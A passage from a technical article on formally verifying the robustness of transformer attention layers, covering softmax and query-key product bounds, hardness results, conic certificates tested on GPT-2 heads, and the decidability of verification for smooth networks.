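To verify whole networks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined their solver with CROWN in a method called Vertex-CROWN. CROWN provides the score intervals and the coefficients, the solver finds the minimum for each query, and Vertex-CROWN adds up the minima. They tested it on small attention models that classify MNIST digits, with image patches as tokens. ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

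| Model | ε | Certified by CROWN | Certified by Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The rates count only images that the model classifies correctly. With two classes, the way CROWN handles softmax caused most of its failures at ε = 0.03. With ten classes, solving softmax exactly still left nearly all images uncertified at the same ε, so either the images really are vulnerable or something else is limiting the proof.

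The gains were also smaller when a feed-forward layer followed the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent at ε = 0.02. For these models the verifier ran both methods and kept the better bound for each wrong label. In a timing test on a similar MNIST model, this took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting and checking the candidates took about 0.02 percent of that time, and computing the intervals and coefficients took nearly all the rest.

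Optimizing the slopes of the lines can also compensate for a loose softmax bound. On a model with several heads and a skip connection around the attention layer, α-CROWN certified 41.0 percent of the images at ε = 0.03, and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7 percent. At ε = 0.05, however, α-CROWN certified 6.7 percent and Vertex-CROWN 16.3 percent. A larger ε widens the score intervals, which makes the curvature of softmax matter more, and adjusting slopes can't remove that curvature.

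### What score intervals throw away

Scores that share a query and come from the same tokens tend to vary together, but bounding each score with a separate interval loses this relationship. Suppose two keys always have the same score, which can be anything between −1 and 1. Their attention weights are then always 0.5 each. The intervals also allow one score to be 1 while the other is −1, which would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

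A score can also be tied to the value it multiplies. Suppose a token is a single number t between −1 and 1, its score is t and its value is −t, and the only other key has a score and value of zero. The attention output is then

$$-t\,\sigma(t),$$

whose largest value on this range is 0.27, at t = −1. A bound that treats the score and the value separately combines the best value, 1, with the largest weight, 0.73, and arrives at 0.73. No input achieves this combination, because the value is highest exactly when the weight is lowest.

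Ataei uses a pair of examples like this to prove that a better formula cannot fix the problem. If one coordinate of the token set the score and another, independent coordinate set the value, the intervals would be the same but the output could actually reach 0.73. A method that uses only the intervals cannot distinguish the two heads, so it has to allow for an output of 0.73 in both.

The verifier loses precision in two more ways when it combines the pieces. It minimizes over each query separately, although there may be no single input that is the worst case for all of them, and it still needs linear bounds for the nonlinear layers that follow. On tiny models with a single query, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that treating the values separately caused about three quarters of the looseness that remained after the exact solution, and that the independent score intervals caused the rest.

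One remedy is to bound differences between scores. For a given query, comparing keys i and j depends only on

$$s_j - s_i = \frac{q \cdot (k_j - k_i)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and changes that affect both scores equally cancel in the subtraction. If the difference is provably negative for every other key j, then key i keeps the largest weight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this test to prove that a head keeps attending most to the same token. It answers a narrower question than the minimum of F, but the question matters when attention is sharp.

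### When softmax nearly picks one key

Dividing all scores by a positive number τ, called the temperature, before softmax makes attention sharper or flatter. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first key's weight rises from 0.67 at τ = 1 to 0.98 at τ = 0.25 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, softmax puts all the weight on the highest score, unless another score ties with it.

The log-sum-exp function shows how close softmax is to this limit. With K keys,

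$$\max_j s_j \;\le\; \tau \log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau} \;\le\; \max_j s_j + \tau \log K.$$

This holds because factoring the largest exponential out of the sum leaves a number between 1 and K. The middle expression is therefore a smooth version of the maximum, and its derivatives with respect to the scores are the attention weights.

The upper bound is exact when all the scores are equal. If the highest score exceeds every other by at least a margin δ, the gap shrinks to at most

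$$\tau \log\!\big(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}\big),$$

as Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, note. For 1,000 keys at τ = 1, the gap can be as large as 6.9 without a margin, but a margin of 10 limits it to 0.044.

The same calculation bounds the attention that goes to the wrong keys. At τ = 1, the weight outside the top key is at most

$$\frac{(K-1)\,e^{-\delta}}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

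The distance from a one-hot pattern, which has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, is twice this amount if we add up the absolute differences of all the weights. The number of keys makes a large difference:

| Margin δ | Most weight outside the top key, 20 keys | Same, 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 |

A margin of 7.5 is enough to keep 99 percent of the attention on one key when there are 20 keys, and a margin of 11.5 is enough when there are 1,000. Every tenfold increase in the number of keys adds about 2.3 to the required margin.

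A verifier can use this bound if it proves the margin for all admissible inputs, for example by showing that one score's lower limit is far enough above every other score's upper limit. It can then replace the attention output with the winning key's value plus an error band, whose width is the leftover weight times the largest distance between that value and any other. Since a value is an affine function of its token, the layer is affine on this set of inputs up to a small error, much like a SiLU neuron whose pre-activation stays above 5.

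### Regions where the same key wins

The winning key divides the possible queries into regions. If the keys are fixed, key i wins wherever

$$q \cdot (k_i - k_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other key } j.$$

These are linear inequalities in q, so each region has flat sides. With keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, the first key wins in the wedge where $q_1 \ge q_2$ and $2q_1 + q_2 \ge 0$, and the other two keys win in the other two wedges. A fourth key at (0, 0) could never win outright, because it would always score zero, and the other three scores add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more.

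Su and Liu identify this partition as a power diagram, which assigns every point to the nearest of several sites after subtracting a fixed weight from each squared distance. Here the sites are the keys, and the weight of a key is its squared length. Expanding the square shows that this rule picks the highest score:

$$|q - k_j|^2 - |k_j|^2 = |q|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j.$$

The partition is the same at every temperature, because dividing all scores by the same positive number and applying softmax never changes their order. The output inside each region does depend on temperature. In the limit τ = 0, it equals the value of the highest-scoring key, so attention with fixed keys and values is piecewise constant. At any positive temperature, the output is analytic and bounded, so it has no linear regions unless it never depends on the query. A whole language model has no linear regions for the same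 reason.

The boundaries are therefore less useful to a verifier than those of a ReLU. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves an affine function on each side. By splitting a set of queries where two keys tie, a verifier can determine which key has the larger weight on each side, but softmax is still curved there, and both weights are 0.5 at the boundary if the other keys are negligible. The output is nearly constant only if the split also establishes a margin, and between the regions with a margin there is always a strip where several keys share the attention.

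With H heads each choosing among N keys, there are at most $N^H$ combinations of winning keys, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 8 heads and 512 keys. Su and Liu extend the count to whole networks at zero temperature, where the maximum number of linear regions grows as a power of N with an exponent proportional to depth. Their model omits normalization and varies one query while holding the context fixed. In an ordinary transformer, the keys also depend on the input, so the inequalities that determine the winning key are quadratic in the token vectors.

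### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Theorists often study transformers with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key, because these models are easier to analyze as programs. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Strobl and colleagues study when an ordinary softmax transformer can do the same computation for inputs of any length.

A theorem by Michael Hahn limits how much softmax attention can act like a branch on long inputs. Suppose that a softmax transformer's weights and position vectors stay bounded as the input length n grows, and that the operations between its attention layers can magnify differences only by a limited factor. Changing one token then changes any output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, because bounded attention scores limit the share of attention any one key can receive. If all scores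 lie between −1 and 1, for example, no key among 1,000 can receive more than about 0.7 percent of the attention. With hard attention, changing one token can switch the output completely at any input length.

A softmax transformer can avoid this limit if its temperature falls as the input gets longer, if its position vectors grow, or if it rounds intermediate results. It can also do so if its normalization omits the small constant under the square root, which lets the normalization become arbitrarily steep. Yang and colleagues work out the first two options.

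They first consider tasks that can be written in temporal logic, with statements such as "the previous token was a 1" or "every token since the last 0 has been a 1". For these, a temperature of 1/n is enough. Attention computes whether each statement is true with an error below 1/4, and a small ReLU layer then corrects the result to exactly 0 or 1:

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34).$$

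This expression is 0 for x between 0 and 1/4, and 1 for x between 3/4 and 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. One such task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it.

Hard-attention transformers in general can hold arbitrary numbers, which rounding would destroy. The temperature then has to depend on γ, the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower score over all inputs of length n. If the numbers in the input vectors grow no faster than a power of n, Yang and colleagues prove that a temperature of order

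$$\frac{\gamma}{\log(n/\gamma)}$$

keeps the output as close to the original as desired. Dividing by this temperature turns the gap γ into a margin of order log(n/γ), in line with the table above, where the margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of keys. The constant in the formula hides a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

These results, like the imitation of maxout networks, concern weights and temperatures chosen for the purpose. A trained language model usually has a fixed temperature, and its scores need not have large gaps between them.

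### Dominant keys in GPT-2

Ataei looked for such gaps in all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The test used five short texts and queries that attend to 5, 9 or 13 keys. Every token vector that a head reads could move in any direction by a fixed fraction of its length, between 0.1 and 2 percent. Ataei calls a key dominant if the lower limit of its score is above the upper limit of every other key's score. Only two of the 6,480 combinations of head, text, position and size of change had a certified dominant key.

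That means a proof could almost never replace attention with a choice of one token, even in these short contexts. However, the count doesn't mean that the top key is usually in doubt. For changes of 0.1 percent, the upper limit on each attention weight was at most about 1.3 times the lower limit in the median case, so a key with twice the weight of any other would normally stay on top. The count is so low that the test was probably stricter than the definition suggests.

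Zhang and colleagues found stable top keys far more often when they bounded score differences in the same model. In the first layer, they proved that the top key stays the same in 70.2 percent of cases when every coordinate of the embedded input changes by up to 0.001. Attacks changed the top key in at least 27.3 percent of cases, so the proofs missed at most 2.5 percent. In the second layer they certified 47.9 percent, but this is not a strict proof because the method relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor.

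Bounding differences explains only part of the contrast with Ataei's count. Plain interval arithmetic certified 52.3 percent of the first-layer cases in the same comparison, so the choice of inputs, layers and allowed changes must also matter.

Individual heads also differ a great deal. Earlier research had identified two first-layer heads, 1 and 10, that attend to a previous copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005 per coordinate, they certified that the top key would not change in all 60 sentences for head 10, but in only one for head 1. For head 10, they still certified 95 percent of the sentences at 0.001, but none at 0.002.

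Even head 10 doesn't necessarily act as a branch, because its top key can stay the same while leading by a very small margin. With 20 keys, the top key might receive barely more than 5 percent of the attention and still count as stable. In that case, a verifier that has identified the top key still has to bound the contributions of the other 19.

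## Why is the product of queries and keys hard to bound?

The exact solution for softmax starts from score intervals that a verifier has already proved. Tight intervals are hard to find because a score is a sum of products of queries and keys, and both factors change with the input, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network only multiplies inputs by fixed weights. The same problem arises when an attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, and when a verifier that breaks softmax into steps multiplies each exponential by a reciprocal.

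### Four planes around a saddle

Let q be one entry of a query and k the matching entry of a key. The graph of their product is a saddle. Along the line k = q it is the parabola q², which bends upward, and along k = −q it is −q², which bends downward. Every tangent plane is therefore above the saddle in some places and below it in others, so the tangent rule for curves doesn't give a bound here.

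The ranges of the two factors provide planes that do work. If q lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and k between $l_k$ and $u_k$, then $q - l_q$ and $u_k - k$ are never negative, and neither is their product. Expanding $(q - l_q)(u_k - k) \ge 0$ gives the first of four inequalities, and the other pairs of differences give the rest:

$$qk \le u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k, \qquad qk \le l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k,$$
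$$qk \ge l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k, \qquad qk \ge u_k q + u_q k - u_q u_k.$$

When q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the upper planes are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k, and the lower planes are −1 − q − k and −1 + q + k. At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but both upper planes equal 1 and both lower planes equal −1.

No other upper plane can be closer to the product at the centre. An upper plane must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because the product is 1 there. Its value at the centre is the average of its values at those two corners, so it is also at least 1 at the centre, where the product is 0. On any box, the smallest possible gap at the centre is the product of the two ranges' half-widths.

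These gaps add up in a score, which for queries and keys of length 64 is the sum of 64 products divided by 8. If every entry can move by 0.1 in either direction, the upper bound on the score is at least 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08 too high at the centre. If every entry can move by 1, the bound is at least 8 too high. A lead of about 7.5 gives one key out of 20 about 99 percent of the attention, so an error of 8 can hide which key gets most of it.

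### The first verifier for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues published the first robustness verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They named two obstacles, "cross-nonlinearity", meaning products and quotients of varying quantities, and "cross-position dependency", meaning that a change to one token affects the others. Their verifier extends back-substitution to products by bounding each product with a plane above and a plane below.

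It always uses the same pair of planes. For two variables q and k in [−1, 1], the upper plane is 1 + q − k and the lower plane is −1 − q − k. No bounding plane has a smaller average gap from the product over the box, but the other pair has the same average gap, because the average of an affine function over a box is its value at the centre, and all four planes are equally far from the product there.

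But the average over a box is a poor guide when q and k vary together, as they can when a token attends to itself and supplies both. Suppose q = k = t, with t between −1 and 1. The product is t², which is never negative, but the fixed lower plane becomes −1 − 2t, which falls to −3 at t = 1. Multiplying the ranges of q and k directly would give a better lower bound of −1.

DeepT (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of noise terms that several quantities can share. If q and k both equal a noise term e between −1 and 1, their product e² lies between 0 and 1, and a zonotope can store it as 0.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new noise term between −1 and 1. If q and k have separate noise terms, their product also becomes a new term, and its connection to q and k is lost. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can also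 limit the combined size of several noise terms, which suits a word vector that may move a fixed distance in any direction. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is notably faster than the 2020 verifier but does not prove more.

### Writing the smaller plane with a ReLU

The product never exceeds either upper plane, $U_1$ or $U_2$, so the smaller of the two at each point is also an upper bound, and usually a much better one than either plane alone. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, $U_1$ is 3 and $U_2$ is −1. But the smaller of two planes has a crease where they meet, so it isn't linear, and back-substitution can propagate only linear functions. Keeping both planes would double the number of cases with every product.

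BuFFeT, the method of *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (by Liu, Zhang and Zhao), starts from the identity

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

If $U_1$ is the smaller, the ReLU is off and $U_1$ remains. If $U_2$ is the smaller, the ReLU is on and the right side is $U_1 - (U_1 - U_2) = U_2$. The crease has become a ReLU, and verifiers have good linear bounds for ReLUs. Since the ReLU has a minus sign, an upper bound on the product requires a lower bound on the ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. This gives

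$$qk \;\le\; U_1 - \alpha\,(U_1 - U_2) = (1 - \alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2.$$

The same steps work for the lower planes, whose maximum is $L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1)$. Setting α = 0 recovers the planes of the 2020 verifier, and α = 1 gives the other pair. For variables in [−1, 1], the upper bound is

$$1 + (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k),$$

a plane that always passes through 1 at the centre and tilts as α changes.

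The best tilt depends on the rest of the network. Suppose later layers compute qk − q + k, whose true maximum on the box is 1. The upper bound is then 1 − 2α(q − k), which has a maximum of 1 + 4α, so α = 0 is exact and α = 1 gives 5. If later layers compute qk + q − k instead, α = 1 is exact and α = 0 gives 5. Tilting also helps when a token attends to itself: at α = 1/2, the lower bound on t² rises from −3 to −1. Raising it further requires splitting the range. If the verifier splits at t = 0, the lower plane for the upper half is 0, the true minimum there.

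BuFFeT comes in two versions. The first follows an existing rule for ReLUs. It computes the range of $U_1 - U_2$, then sets α to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 if it extends further below. But if this range is computed from the separate ranges of q and k, it always extends equally far in both directions, by the product of their widths. The rule can therefore select one plane over the other only with tighter limits that reflect how q and k vary together. The second version adjusts every α by gradient descent until it proves the property or reaches its step limit, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of activation bounds.

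Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers for movie reviews and Yelp reviews. Eight were standard transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. All used ReLUs, and the standard models' normalization did not divide by the standard deviation. They ran 140 tasks per model, each to find the largest change to one word's vector that provably left the classification unchanged.

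On one-layer models, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 verifier. On six-layer models, the verified change was up to 1.8 times as large as the older verifier's with the rule, and up to 3.6 times as large with optimization. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. The rule did worse than the older verifier on some tasks, and optimization did worse once. On six-layer movie-review models, a search took 974 seconds on average with optimization, compared with 13 with the rule and 11 with the older verifier.

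We also can't infer much about real word substitutions from a verified distance, because the region around a word's vector may contain few other words. Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge this limit and suggest combining BuFFeT with methods that build regions around meaningful substitutes.

### Curved bounds and their tangents

Huang and colleagues arrived at the same family of tilted planes by a different argument. Every plane that mixes the two upper planes has the same average gap, so a verifier can choose freely among them without losing anything by that measure. They also tried a second family, based on a curved bound. For variables in [−1, 1], it is

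$$qk \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac12 (q - k)^2.$$

The right side minus qk equals $1 - \tfrac12(q^2 + k^2)$, which is never negative on the box. The curved bound bends downward everywhere, so every plane tangent to it is also an upper bound. Huang and colleagues proved that the curved bound has the smallest average gap of all quadratic bounds that bend this way.

| Upper bound on qk in [−1, 1] | Average gap | Gap at the centre |
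|---|---|---|
| One tilted plane | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − (q − k)²/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The smaller of the two planes, 1 − \|q − k\| | 1/3 | 1 |

However, a verifier that propagates linear functions cannot use the curved bound itself, only its tangents. These are never better than the tilted planes. A tangent with slope c in the direction q − k is

$$1 + \tfrac12 c^2 + c\,(q - k),$$

which lies c²/2 above the tilted plane with the same slope. Tilted planes have slopes only between −1 and 1, but where a tangent is steeper, one of the two original planes lies below it on the whole box.

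Huang and colleagues found the same in experiments on similar sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. They computed the largest change to one word's vector that each method could verify as safe, using three measures of size. The tilted planes increased the average safe change by between 0.3 and 10 percent over the 2020 verifier. The tangents produced smaller safe changes than the tilted planes in every setting, and smaller ones than the fixed planes on one-layer movie-review models. For three layers, the new methods took up to 100 seconds per check, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes.

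### Hiding a graph problem in a score

Better planes still leave the gap at the centre. Ataei proves that, for some attention heads, no efficient method can avoid such losses unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. The task is to find the highest value that the output of one head with fixed weights can reach in a chosen direction.

The proof translates the maximum-cut problem into this task. That problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size) could be turned into one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

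The head in the proof has two tokens. One supplies the query and has a coordinate for each row of a matrix Q. The other is a key with a coordinate for each vertex of the graph. Every coordinate can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Each edge between vertices i and j gives Q two rows: one has 1 in column i and −1 in column j, and the other has the signs reversed. The head's weights make the key's score equal to

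$$s = \frac{u^\top Q\,v}{T},$$

where u and v are the coordinates of the query token and the key token, and T is the sum of the absolute values in Q. The query token's score for itself is zero.

This score is linear in each coordinate separately, so it reaches its maximum at some choice of −1 or 1 for every coordinate. The signs in v then divide the vertices into two groups. With the best choice of u, the two rows of an edge together contribute 4 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The largest value of $u^\top Q v$ is therefore four times the maximum cut.

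The key has value 1 and the query token has value 0, so the head's output is σ(s). For a triangle, T is 12 and any division cuts at most two of the three edges, so the largest score is 8/12 and the largest output is about 0.66. A division that cut all three edges would give an output of 0.73, so a verifier that proved the output stays below 0.7 would also prove that no such division exists.

Softmax adds almost no difficulty here because σ preserves the order of the scores. The values are constant, so only the product of query and key makes the task hard.

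The second theorem shows that good approximations are hard to compute. It covers two-token heads whose highest and lowest possible scores differ by between 1.12 and 2, enough to change the ratio of the two attention weights by a factor of 3 to 7. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give an upper bound whose error is at most 1/200 of the output's full range. Such a bound would determine the maximum cut of a graph to within 4 percent, and Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it even to within about 6 percent unless P = NP.

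These theorems concern the worst heads someone could construct, so they do not show that heads in trained models are hard to bound. The two tokens also need more coordinates as the graph grows. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard too, as Huang and colleagues note, so the theorems don't distinguish attention from those networks. The proof depends on boxes, whose corners represent the divisions of the graph. If the same two tokens move within balls around zero instead, the largest score is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more keys or with varying values.

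### When the worst case is easy to find

If the query stays fixed, each score is an affine function of a single token and the problem separates. Let $h_j$ be the value of key j in the chosen direction. The output can reach a number λ exactly when some admissible input satisfies

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

Each term depends on only one token, so a verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. This sum falls as λ rises, and the λ at which it reaches zero is the exact worst case. The verifier can find that λ to any accuracy by bisection.

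The earlier head with output −tσ(t) shows the benefit. One key has score t and value −t, with t between −1 and 1, and the other has score and value zero. The equation becomes

$$-\lambda + \max_{-1 \le t \le 1} e^t(-t - \lambda) = 0,$$

whose solution is λ ≈ 0.27, the true maximum. Score intervals alone gave 0.73.

The problem is also easy when each word can only be replaced by words from a given list, even if the query's word can change. If each of 20 words has ten possible versions, there are $10^{20}$ sentences, but fixing the query's version leaves a problem of the kind just described, and there are only ten such problems to solve. This method handles one head whose tokens vary independently. In later layers of a transformer, tokens don't vary independently, because each one already depends on all the words the earlier layers let it attend to.

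| What can vary | Finding the head's worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in intervals, with fixed values | exact, by sorting |
| Keys and values in boxes or balls, with a fixed query | exact, in polynomial time |
| Every token, within a list of candidates | exact, in polynomial time |
| Query and key in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range of 1.12 to 2 | no guaranteed bound within 1/200 of the output's range in polynomial time, unless P = NP |

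### Bounding the products together

For a moving query, Ataei bounds all the products of a head together. Suppose a query and a key each have 64 entries, both start at zero, and each can move a distance ρ in any direction. Any single entry can reach ρ, so using separate planes for each product allows each of the 64 products to reach ρ², and their total to reach 64ρ². But the entries cannot all reach ρ at once, and the true maximum of $q \cdot k$ is ρ².

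Ataei's certificate captures this with a separate variable for every product. It collects these variables in a matrix X, which for an actual input contains every product of two entries of the vector (1, token changes, attention weights). Scores and outputs are linear functions of X. When X comes from an actual input, $w^\top X w$ is a square for any vector w, so it is never negative. The certificate requires $w^\top X w \ge 0$ for every w, which makes X positive semidefinite, but it doesn't require X to come from an actual input. In the example with 64 entries, this condition is enough to lower the bound to ρ².

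The method represents softmax using the logarithm $t_j$ of each attention weight $a_j$. The solver can represent the inequality $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly because it describes a convex set. The opposite inequality, $a_j \le e^{t_j}$, is not convex, so a chord of the exponential replaces $e^{t_j}$ as the upper bound on $a_j$. The result is a conic program, a type of convex optimization problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

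The certificate's gap shrinks with the square of the allowed change, while the output's range shrinks only in proportion to it. For small changes, halving the change therefore roughly halves the gap relative to the range. Rounding can make the solver's upper bound false, however. In a preliminary run, the bound was lower than a value that a real input attained in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to recompute a safe bound that allows for rounding.

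### Single heads of GPT-2

Ataei compared the certificate with CROWN and α-CROWN on the same GPT-2 heads and texts used in the search for dominant keys, again letting each token vector move by a fixed fraction of its length. The query attended to five keys, and the verifiers bounded the output in its original direction. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the worst case, as a percentage of the output's range. When the query moves, the worst case is the highest output that a search found.

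| Query | Allowed change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate | Median ratio of CROWN's gap to the certificate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.4 |
| fixed | 1% | 11% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 4.5 |
| fixed | 2% | 26% | 20% | 4.8% | 4.7 |
| moving | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 7.8 |
| moving | 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% | 8.6 |
| moving | 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% | 11.8 |
| moving | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% | 22.2 |

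The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases. With a moving query and a change of 1 percent, CROWN's bound typically exceeded the worst case by more than twice the output's range. Further optimization didn't help α-CROWN on one text, where the median ratio stayed almost the same from 20 to 500 steps.

The tighter bound takes much longer to compute. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The certificate's median time was 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a moving one, rising to 382 seconds with 13 keys and a moving query. For a fixed query, the exact method is better because its median time on GPT-2 was 0.13 seconds.

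The certificate also becomes less accurate as the context grows. Across queries with 5, 9 or 13 keys, its median gap was 13.5 percent of the range for changes of 1 percent and 21 percent for changes of 2 percent. These contexts are short, and each calculation covers only one head.

### Softmax or the product?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks and that "softmax attention is the reason". Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key instead. The two claims are largely compatible because they concern different kinds of difficulty. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi look at where existing verifiers lose precision, and on some of their models, solving softmax exactly removed most of CROWN's failures. Ataei asks which part no efficient algorithm can solve exactly in general. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's sorting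 method supports Ataei's answer because it shows that softmax is easy once the scores have independent intervals.

Softmax is not the only reason, though. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax, which has finitely many affine pieces. This removes the exponentials but leaves the products, so finding the largest change that such a transformer provably tolerates still required a program with quadratic constraints as well as whole-number variables.

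A small test of BuFFeT suggests the opposite. Liu, Zhang and Zhao compared lower bounds on the margin between the correct and wrong labels in a three-layer movie-review model. On average, the log-sum-exp bounds on softmax raised the margin bound by 1.2 percent, BuFFeT's planes by 0.5 percent, and both together by 1.6 percent. But these gains depend on how loose the original bounds were, so they don't show which operation is harder to bound.

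The GPT-2 heads give a more direct comparison, because fixing the query makes every score a linear function and removes the query-key products. At a change of 1 percent, CROWN's median gap was 11 percent of the output's range with a fixed query and 217 percent with a moving one. Some of that increase comes from the attention weights, whose logarithms can vary more than twice as far when the query moves. Even with a fixed query, CROWN's gap was more than four times the certificate's, so softmax and the link between weights and values also cause some of the looseness.

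Splitting score intervals can tighten the certificate further. On one text, with 24 conic programs per head and changes of 1 percent, it reduced the median distance between the certificate and the best output found, from 8.7 to 2.0 percent of the range. With a fixed query, enough splits make the gap arbitrarily small. With a moving query, Ataei's guarantee keeps a term proportional to the product of how far the query can move and how far the key can move. Splitting the sets of admissible tokens would reduce this term, but splitting the scores does not.

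## Is there an algorithm that always settles a question about a smooth network?

A verifier that relies on splitting may never finish on a smooth network if the property holds without any margin. On a ReLU network, checking every activation pattern always ends with the right answer. Verifying ReLU networks is therefore decidable, which means that a sound and complete algorithm exists for every instance of this yes-or-no problem. It is also NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that every violation has short evidence that is easy to check. The evidence is an activation pattern, because a single linear program can confirm that the pattern contains a violation.

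Smooth networks could still have such an algorithm even though splitting fails. No amount of splitting can prove that GELU(d) − GELU(−d) − d never exceeds zero, but one line of algebra can, since Φ(d) + Φ(−d) = 1. Whether some algorithm can always find such an argument depends on a question that the logician Alfred Tarski asked around 1950.

### Tarski's problem

Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any sentence about the real numbers is true or false, if the sentence uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". An example is "for every x there exists a y with y² = x", which is false because x can be negative. He then asked whether this is still possible when sentences can also contain the exponential function.

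A theory of the real numbers usually becomes undecidable when it can define the whole numbers. If we add the sine function instead of the exponential function, the equation sin(x) = 0 picks out the multiples of π, so sentences about real numbers can encode sentences about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. Arithmetic and exponentials can't define the set of whole numbers, because Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every set of real numbers they define consists of finitely many intervals and points.

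The main reason to expect an algorithm is a conjecture by Stephen Schanuel. Take n real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none of them is a sum of rational multiples of the others. According to the conjecture, at least n of the 2n numbers consisting of these and their exponentials are algebraically independent, so that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links them. For the numbers 1 and e, the exponentials are e and $e^e$, so the conjecture implies that no such equation links e and $e^e$. (The full conjecture also covers complex numbers.)

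A decision algorithm has to recognize when a number is exactly zero. Computing more digits eventually reveals any number that isn't zero, but if the number is zero, the computation produces zeros forever. Schanuel's conjecture is roughly that exponentials satisfy no equations except those that algebra can explain. If it is true, a search for such an explanation will succeed whenever the number is zero. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if the conjecture is true. They also showed that a positive answer is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

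*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a simpler reason why an algorithm would exist. Its axioms describe an ordered field in which every nonempty bounded set that a formula can define has a least upper bound, together with a function exp that equals its own derivative and has exp(0) = 1. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, these axioms prove or refute every sentence, so a program could list all possible proofs until one settles the question. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so any answer the program gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program always stops, which remains an open problem. The program would be far too slow to use.

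Both questions remain open. D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026). A structure is o-minimal if its formulas can define only finite unions of intervals and points on the real line. According to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), the real numbers with addition and multiplication alone are the only o-minimal structure known to be decidable.

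### From networks to exponentials and back

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a verification problem. Their networks have rational weights and use the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic unit,

$$\tau(x) = \ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1).$$

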